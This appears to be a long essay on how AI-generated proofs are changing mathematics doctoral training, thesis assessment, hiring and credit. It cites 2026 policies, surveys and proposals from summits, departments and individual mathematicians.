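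Koberda proposes two modes of work. In independent mode, students work without AI to develop a skill or show that they have it. In augmented mode, they may use AI as aggressively as they like for research. The choice depends on how handing over a task would affect the student's education. Formatting a bibliography teaches little mathematics, so AI may as well do it. But a first-year student who has AI prove every lemma misses the practice needed to judge the proofs. Koberda calls this "premature offloading".

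Glickenstein's version for courses is an "AI proof audit", in which students ask a model for a proof, mark the unjustified steps and replace them with valid arguments. For larger projects, they add a short appendix explaining what they used AI for, what they rejected and how they checked the rest.

Audits could take a lot of faculty time if instructors had to examine a new AI-written proof every week. Instructors could instead assign solutions that First Proof's referees have already checked. One of these contains a subtle mistake about invariant measures and would suit students in that field.

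Some mathematicians reject this kind of training. Florida State University's *AI and mathematical research* lists a talk in which Max Weinreich argued for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics and proposed ways for departments and journals to act together against it. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) advises both graduate students who use AI and those who avoid it. He urges them to keep to proven ways of learning mathematics, share ideas with other people, organize with fellow students, and consider what AI infrastructure does to land and communities.

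The educational objection, that students may become dependent on AI before they can check it, is harder to answer. This seems to have happened to the high-school students in Turkey who practiced with an ordinary chatbot. Doctoral students are more experienced and have stronger reasons to learn, but the same thing could happen to them in an unfamiliar field. Koberda admits that nobody yet knows whether AI offers a shortcut to the judgment he wants students to develop. This is a good reason to teach the independent mode first, and to let students who object to AI complete the degree without it.

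A group of symplectic geometers, who study a kind of geometry that grew out of the physics of motion, wrote Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They say mathematicians must decide which research questions are important, and that delegating this decision to a machine is "never acceptable". Their rule would be hard to apply literally, since a student can ask AI for a hundred questions and pick one. But choosing the one worth pursuing takes judgment, and an adviser can ask the student to defend the choice.

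### When AI solves a student's problem in the third year

Consider a student who started in fall 2024 and is working on the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. The conjecture is that every such set in n-dimensional space has dimension n, under a definition of dimension that allows fractions. A partial result shows that in four-dimensional space the dimension is at least 3 + c for some number c between 0 and 1. Her adviser has asked her to prove this for a larger c, and does not expect her to prove the full conjecture.

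The October release comes out on October 6, early in her third year, and includes a proof that the dimension is 4. If the proof is right, it immediately implies every bound she could have hoped to prove, because 4 is at least 3 + c for any c she could reach. Her adviser might suggest moving on to five dimensions, but twenty days later OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture settles that case too.

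She should first check that the new theorem covers her problem by comparing the statements and finding out whether a Lean proof exists. Then she should write up what she had already proved, because her bound is still evidence of her ability even though it is no longer new. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from the October research summit, recommends valuing the expertise people gain from independent proofs and partial progress, even when AI-generated work overlaps with theirs.

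Next she could study the model's proof. After two years on the same problem, she is better prepared for this than almost anyone. She might find that her own method gives more information about a special class of sets, or that one step of the model's proof also works for a different problem. Either could lead to a new theorem.

Her examiners could test her understanding by asking about a simple variation, in which a set contains a segment in every direction within a three-dimensional slice of the space but in no other direction. If all the segments lie inside the slice, the set has dimension at most 3. Any correct proof that a Kakeya set has dimension 4 must therefore use the directions that leave the slice, and she should be able to show where it does so, which she could not do by reciting a summary.

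Under Koberda's model, her thesis would also explain how the problem arose, which approaches failed, how the results fit into the field and what she used AI for. He still thinks a thesis should ordinarily contain a substantive mathematical contribution. If she had only a bound that had become redundant and a clear account of someone else's proof, a committee would have to decide whether that was enough.

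The strongest objection to accepting such a thesis is that it could lower the standard for the degree. A committee might excuse weak work because AI had solved the problem first, while students whose problems AI had not solved would still have to finish them. A fairer test is whether the partial results would have been respectable on October 5. If so, the model's success a day later did not make the student any less capable. A demanding defense would help the committee distinguish respectable partial results from weak work.

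The right decision also depends on how far along the student is. A fifth-year student with a nearly finished thesis should be able to submit it, while one who had chosen the same topic only a month earlier would lose little by changing it. A third-year student has the hardest choice, since she has already worked for two years but may need another year or more of funding to develop something new. Departments would spare students much anxiety by agreeing on a policy before this happens.

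### What departments have changed

Tang and Zhao report new rules for Harvard's introductory courses but none for its doctoral program. Several other universities already had AI policies that apply to graduate students. Glickenstein, who revised his paper on the day the summit opened, describes the following:

| University | Work the policy covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame (mathematics) | Comprehensive examinations, theses and dissertations | No AI-generated content without approval; students disclose approved use |
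| Northwestern (mathematics) | Homework in graduate courses | AI may aid understanding, but students write and check their own solutions |
| Georgia | Theses and dissertations | No generative AI unless the student's committee authorizes it |
| Auburn | Graduate research and writing | Students disclose AI use and need their committee's approval |
| Illinois State | Theses, dissertations and comprehensive examinations | Students disclose all AI use to their committee |
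| Arizona State | Final projects, including dissertations | The student's committee decides how much AI is acceptable, and what kind |

Nearly all of these policies govern permission and disclosure, which Glickenstein considers insufficient without changes to the assessments. Leaving decisions to a committee lets the rules fit the student's field, which is a clear advantage because AI use that is routine in computational mathematics could replace most of the work in another field. But it also means that two students in the same department may face very different rules.

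The summit's recommendations have at least reached other departments. Florida State University invited a summit participant, Gigliola Staffilani of MIT, to speak about them. The university also held an online panel a week after the summit in response to questions from graduate students and other early-career researchers. Florida State University's *Mathematics at a Turning Point* (2026) describes the job market for mathematics PhDs as "already fragile".

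Dartmouth College will not admit new mathematics PhD students next year, according to *It Is a Small Math Program* (D'Agostino, 2026). Susan D'Agostino, who earned her doctorate there, links the decision to the college's effort to cut $50 million in spending, so AI may have had nothing to do with it. She argues that AI makes programs like Dartmouth's more necessary.

### Should students still start a PhD?

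Some advisers are unsure what to tell students who want to start a doctorate. According to Koberda, the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that a conventional project could prepare them for a career that may no longer exist in recognizable form. This is an honest response to the uncertainty, but if most advisers did the same, few young mathematicians would soon be left to check or explain what AI produces.

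Koberda and Alex Kontorovich discuss the same worry in Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026). Kontorovich says that PhD students are hearing from all directions that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they can, but he thinks people will still earn a living from mathematics.

Koberda argues that a society needs experts who can question the output of machines, much as airlines still need trained pilots despite good autopilots. This is a strong reason to keep training some mathematicians, but it doesn't indicate how many, and a student deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate needs to know roughly how many jobs there will be. Advisers can't supply that number, but they can say so openly and help students prepare for work outside universities. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) had already recommended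 broader curricula in March, before the largest AI results.

Professors have done most of the talking in this debate, although students have more at stake. So three mathematicians at MIT surveyed graduate students and postdocs about their careers, their use of AI and its effect on their research for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). They kept the responses anonymous, which makes it easier for people who depend on senior mathematicians for jobs to be frank.

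An anonymous PhD student gave a more personal account in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026). The student had planned an academic career but now intends to leave after finishing the doctorate, and is heartbroken about it. The student felt that the profession was turning into "something I did not sign up for", and was frightened by how quickly a company could disrupt an entire academic discipline. Job security and AI's superior ability were not the reasons for leaving. The summit's recommendations, even if a department adopted all of them, might therefore not be enough to keep this student.

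## How should mathematicians be judged when proofs are easy to produce?

On October 22, the day after the Crimson published its article, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry began the two-day research summit at Harvard. The topics included how departments should decide whom to hire and promote. For decades departments had relied mainly on a candidate's published theorems, and AI was making that evidence much less useful.

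### Why committees relied on theorems

A hiring committee has to compare people whose work most of its members can't follow in detail. A geometer and a statistician may have to help choose between a number theorist and a logician. Published theorems made this manageable. Each paper had a date, which showed who was first, and the journal's referees had already read the proof, so a committee could go by the journal's reputation instead of checking the proof itself.

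In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker of Georgia Tech, who sits on several editorial boards, describes two assumptions committees make when they judge mathematicians by where they publish. They treat publication in a prestigious journal as a sign that a paper is good, and good papers as a sign that a mathematician is able. The second assumption was safe as long as only a well-trained person could prove an important theorem.

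Some invented numbers show how quickly it can fail. Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are outstanding. Without AI, half of the outstanding applicants and a tenth of the others have recently proved a strong theorem. That makes 10 outstanding people and 8 others, so an applicant with such a theorem is outstanding with probability

10 ÷ (10 + 8) ≈ 56%.

Now suppose that AI raises these shares to 90% and 80%. Then 18 outstanding people and 64 others have a strong theorem, and the probability is

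18 ÷ (18 + 64) ≈ 22%.

The committee could have picked a name at random and been right 20% of the time. There is nothing wrong with the theorems in this example, but they hardly help the committee tell the applicants apart.

### Tao on scarce and abundant proofs

Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon in the spring that mathematics was moving "from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". In a talk at Stanford, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he compared this to genetics, where cheap gene sequencing had turned a shortage of data into a flood.

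Tao (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an August essay based on a public lecture. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI speeds up the first two far more than the others, so proofs appear faster than people can absorb them. Tao points out that mathematicians designed their journals, prizes and hiring criteria for a time when proofs were scarce.

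When people found proofs slowly, they usually learned a good deal about the subject, so rewarding the first proof also rewarded much of the later work. In the Stanford talk, Tao gave an example of how AI could produce a formal proof without that learning. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages. If AI turned it into a million lines of unreadable Lean, mathematicians would know that the theorem was correct, but anyone who then wanted to write a well-organized formal version would no longer be first and would have much less reason to try.

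In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, describes using AI to solve a significant open problem about queues, then spending three weeks with an adviser turning a correct proof into a clear one. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. The extra work helped every future reader, but Harlev could have lost the credit by delaying publication.

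Papers already appear to be piling up. Harlev reports that monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics. Lehalle (2026) writes in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that several journals have stopped evaluating new manuscripts because of automated submissions.

Lehalle, an applied mathematician at the École Polytechnique, also thinks that most papers were never mainly about correctness. When he and a co-author submitted one of their papers, the discussion was mostly about whether to split it in two. He wants authors to explain why they chose a problem, which steps of the proof limit the result, and which steps others could reuse. A committee could learn a lot about an applicant from such choices if the applicant made them, but a language model can also write a persuasive paragraph about why a problem matters.

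### What the research summit recommended

The summit's five working groups covered the evaluation and publication of research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formalization, and collaboration with AI companies. Harvard CMSA published the groups' recommendations, many of which would reward work that used to get little credit.

Under these recommendations, mathematicians would get credit for contributing to knowledge if they turned a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics, posed a good new question, formalized a theorem or maintained a shared database. The participants want mathematicians to stop placing the most value on the first proof of a result, especially when an AI tool could have supplied it with little work.

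They also suggest that a paper using a theorem should cite whatever account of it will help readers most. This would reward good explanations, but discoverers might lose some recognition, because the clearest account of a theorem often comes later. The Advisory Group had asked AI companies to cite the paper that first introduced an idea. An author can follow both recommendations by citing two papers, though a committee that counts citations would still have to decide which kind matters more.

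Large collaborations need a different kind of credit. In Tao's Equational Theories Project, contributors worked out which of about 4,000 laws of algebra imply which others, settling all 22 million questions within three months. Conventional theorem-proving software could handle about 95% of them, and roughly 100 hard cases needed people. The alphabetical author list customary in mathematics would not show who solved the hard cases and who organized the rest.

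The summit's participants propose borrowing a practice from the laboratory sciences, where papers can state who did the investigation, checking, writing and so on. If a paper does not separate these roles, all its authors should understand it in detail and answer for its claims, even if Lean has accepted the proof.

In hiring, they would keep deep mathematical expertise central but accept more kinds of evidence for it. Applicants might submit an explanatory video or a statement about how they communicate mathematics. Letter writers would describe a wider range of work, and departments would name that work in their criteria for hiring, promotion and admission.

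During the transition, departments could also accept research statements that do not mention future plans. An applicant may send a statement to dozens of committees, and any reader could give a promising problem described in it to a model. One respondent to *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* felt that people could no longer mention open problems or future directions even in a published paper.

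The other recommendations extend beyond any one department. The participants want connected, curated repositories of mathematics, and publication formats that allow databases and interactive work. They also want experts in each subject to guide the building of reusable formal libraries. Experts are needed because a formal proof can be correct and still be useless to anyone who wants to build on it, as in Tao's example of the unreadable million lines.

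### What a department can do now

The participants said some of their advice on evaluation was ready to use immediately. Most of the rest needs money or agreement from others.

| Recommendation | What a department can do now | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Credit exposition, formalization and shared projects | Name them in its criteria for hiring and promotion | Outside letter writers have to value them too |
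| Accept new kinds of evidence | Invite videos or communication statements; stop requiring future plans | Very little |
| Credit people in large collaborations | Ask applicants what they did in each project | Projects have to record who did what |
| Build shared repositories | Count building or curating one as scholarly work | Many institutions have to share the cost |
| Build reusable formal libraries | Promote people who maintain them | Experts have to agree on definitions and standards |
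| Form partnerships with AI companies | Offer flexible leave and joint appointments | Companies have to accept the terms |

Harlev wanted faster change and in September, a month before the summit, urged committees to rewrite their job listings for the current hiring season without waiting for the profession to agree. If every department waits, applicants have to keep producing papers quickly because their competitors will. Rewriting the listings now might leave applicants facing different criteria at every university, but they would at least know what the criteria were.

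Many early-career mathematicians evidently do not know how they will be judged. The early-career survey drew 268 responses from graduate students and postdocs, nearly all of them before the October release. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. One respondent called uncertainty about evaluation criteria the biggest source of stress about the job market. The survey was informal, and worried people may have been more likely to answer it, so the true share could be lower.

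The summit's participants acknowledged that many of their changes "may temporarily place greater burdens on faculty". They thought the effort worthwhile because students and young colleagues need support. But some of the burden would come back every year. If 400 people apply for a position, each sends a ten-minute video and two professors watch every one, the department spends

400 × 2 × 10 = 8,000 minutes,

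or about 133 hours, before it has read any mathematics. A department could avoid most of this by watching only the videos of people it has already shortlisted.

Committees that count expository papers may soon find them less useful as evidence, as they now do with theorems, because AI can write explanations too. Tao warns that a proof can be too smoothly written. In a human proof, readers can see from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark where the author struggled and where they should slow down. At Stanford he doubted that companies could train models to digest proofs, because the models might learn to produce text that only looks like a good explanation.

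### Talks and conversation as evidence

In an essay dated the day before the October release, Etingof and Gerovitch propose relying less on written work of any kind. They want hiring to depend more on talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work. They would still read papers but not treat them as decisive on their own. They think the profession has an "ownership culture" built around priority and publication records, and that it should instead value understanding, judgment and the ability to communicate.

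Tao similarly suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. Bryna Kra, who took part in the doctoral summit in September, also wants mathematicians to find "other ways to assess understanding", according to WebWire's account of the MIT panel.

These proposals have an advantage over the summit's new application documents, because a chatbot can draft a communication statement in a minute but can't answer questions for an applicant at a blackboard. As in a thesis defense, applicants who used AI to find a proof could still do well if they had mastered the proof.

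### Who will tell human from AI contributions?

Baker reports that editors seem to be agreeing to judge the quality of the mathematics and disregard how much of it came from AI. He supports this but thinks it leaves a major question open: "If journals do not distinguish between human and AI contributions, who will?" He suggests that hiring, tenure and prize committees might, but doesn't say how they could.

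One answer is to have authors disclose how they used AI. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that journals and conferences should urgently require detailed accounts. He opens with his own, stating that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself. Readers can learn much more from this than from a statement that he used AI.

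But disclosure works only if people have no strong reason to lie. If committees mark applicants down for using AI, the honest ones lose to those who hide it, while ignoring the disclosures leaves Baker's question unanswered. One doctoral student in the early-career survey doubted that people were being truthful. Another had found AI useless but feared for their reputation because people now seemed to assume that everyone used it. Neither student could prove from a finished paper whether its author had used AI.

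Sophie Huiberts, who has sat on several hiring committees, suggests a simpler reform in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*. Committees would judge applicants on three papers of their choice, with a research statement as a guide to their future work. Several European funders already limit how many publications they consider. Under Huiberts's proposal, applicants would gain little by using AI to write 30 papers instead of three, and they could spend three weeks improving a proof, as Harlev did, without hurting their chances.

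However, the rule doesn't establish who wrote the three papers. It also relies on the research statement for information that the summit's participants would let applicants leave out. A department could combine the two ideas by reading three papers and asking about future plans in a confidential interview.

### Can a committee talk to hundreds of people?

Suppose 400 people apply for a position. If three professors spent an hour with each applicant, they would need

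400 × 3 × 1 = 1,200 hours.

No department could do this for every opening. It would have to choose perhaps 20 people to interview, and it would choose them from their papers and letters. Now suppose that 40 of the applicants would be the most impressive in conversation but that papers reveal nothing about which ones they are. A shortlist of 20 would include, on average, only

40 × (20 ÷ 400) = 2

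of them. So even if the interviews were perfect, most of the people that Etingof and Gerovitch want to find would never get one.

A middle round of 15-minute video calls would help. Two professors could interview 100 applicants together in 50 hours of combined time, then invite the best to give talks. Fifteen minutes is too short for the sustained exchange that Etingof and Gerovitch have in mind, but it's long enough to discover that someone can't explain their own main theorem. Departments could also share the work by recording talks for several committees to watch, although the committees couldn't ask the speaker questions.

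The fairness of an interview depends a great deal on how the committee runs it. In a study of other jobs, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated that interview scores correlate with later job performance at 0.42 when interviewers ask everyone comparable questions and score the answers systematically, but only at 0.19 when they do not. A correlation of 0 would mean that interviews predict nothing, and 1 would mean that they predict performance perfectly. These estimates may not carry over to mathematicians, whose best work can take years to recognize, but they are a reason to be wary of informal blackboard interviews with no agreed questions.

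### Whom would conversation favor?

Conversation, like the oral examinations that Thomas Koberda worried about, would favor quick, confident speakers. Someone who needs a week to answer a question, but then answers it better than anyone else, would do badly. Students from departments like Harvard's would also have an advantage, because they meet many of their future interviewers at seminars and have watched hundreds of good talks.

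Publication records are biased too, and AI is adding to the bias. A committee that gives up conversation because it favors confident speakers may end up favoring people with money. In the early-career survey, 62% of the 181 people who said how they paid for an AI subscription paid at least part of it themselves. One respondent feared a "class struggle" between those who could afford the most powerful models and those who could not. Baker has the same worry about access to computing.

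Sending some questions a few days ahead would help slower thinkers, and letting applicants choose between a talk and a written exchange would help nervous ones. Both give applicants time to consult a model, so a committee would need at least a short live discussion afterward. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, advises anyone changing the incentives to consider how the change would affect different groups, especially underrepresented ones. A department could start by comparing who reaches its shortlist under the old and new criteria.

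Mathematicians also differ in temperament. Timothy Gowers objected to the Fields Medalists' declaration partly because some mathematicians care most about solving problems. A system that rewards explanation would suit other people better. Some early-career mathematicians said they would not much enjoy a job that consisted mainly of digesting proofs found by machines.

### How would people who refuse AI fare?

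Mathematicians who avoid AI would do worst if committees went on counting papers. In the early-career survey, a doctoral student who avoids AI in order to learn reported that fellow students who used it had published more. Under Huiberts's three-paper rule, this student would need only a few good papers. They might have an edge in an oral examination, because they worked through every step of their proofs themselves.

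The summit's recommendations would less consistently help applicants who refuse AI. Its participants want mathematicians to keep opportunities to contribute without AI tools, but they also want to give credit for new methods of using those tools, which these applicants can't earn. This does little harm if a department treats the items on the list as alternatives, but adding up points for each item would make AI use part of the job.

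Etingof and Gerovitch likewise respect people who choose not to use AI, but warn that "there is no button to opt out". Someone else can still give a model the problem such a person is working on and solve it first. Departments can protect people who don't use AI from penalties for publishing less, but they can't prevent others from solving their problems this way.

### Partnership with companies that some mathematicians distrust

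The summit's participants also want universities, government and industry to build sustained partnerships, guided by the mathematical community, to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety. They say these partnerships must center on people, especially trainees, and recommend internships and easier movement between universities and companies.

Many mathematicians are much warier. Schlank worries about the companies' profit motive, and Riva avoids their products. Two weeks before the summit, the Association for Human Mathematics had asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. AGMAI, Wood's advisory group, talks to the companies but does not endorse their testing of problems on internal models.

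One can want partnerships with the companies and still distrust them, as long as the terms don't rely on their goodwill. This was tested three days after the summit ended, when OpenAI announced a partnership with the "shepherds", mathematicians the company had chosen itself. The Advisory Group objected to the arrangement.

Partnerships with AI companies could also distort the new ways of judging mathematicians. A student who spends a summer at one may get to use a model unavailable outside the company, and return with theorems that no competitor could have proved. If departments also give credit for working with industry, that student benefits twice from one opportunity, and the company has influenced who gets an academic job. Committees could limit this by asking applicants to disclose special access and discounting results that depended on it.

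A university has the most bargaining power before it signs an agreement. It could insist that its students remain free to publish what they find, including a model's failures, and that other mathematicians get access to the results at the same time. A company that mainly wants publicity would have little reason to let students publish freely.
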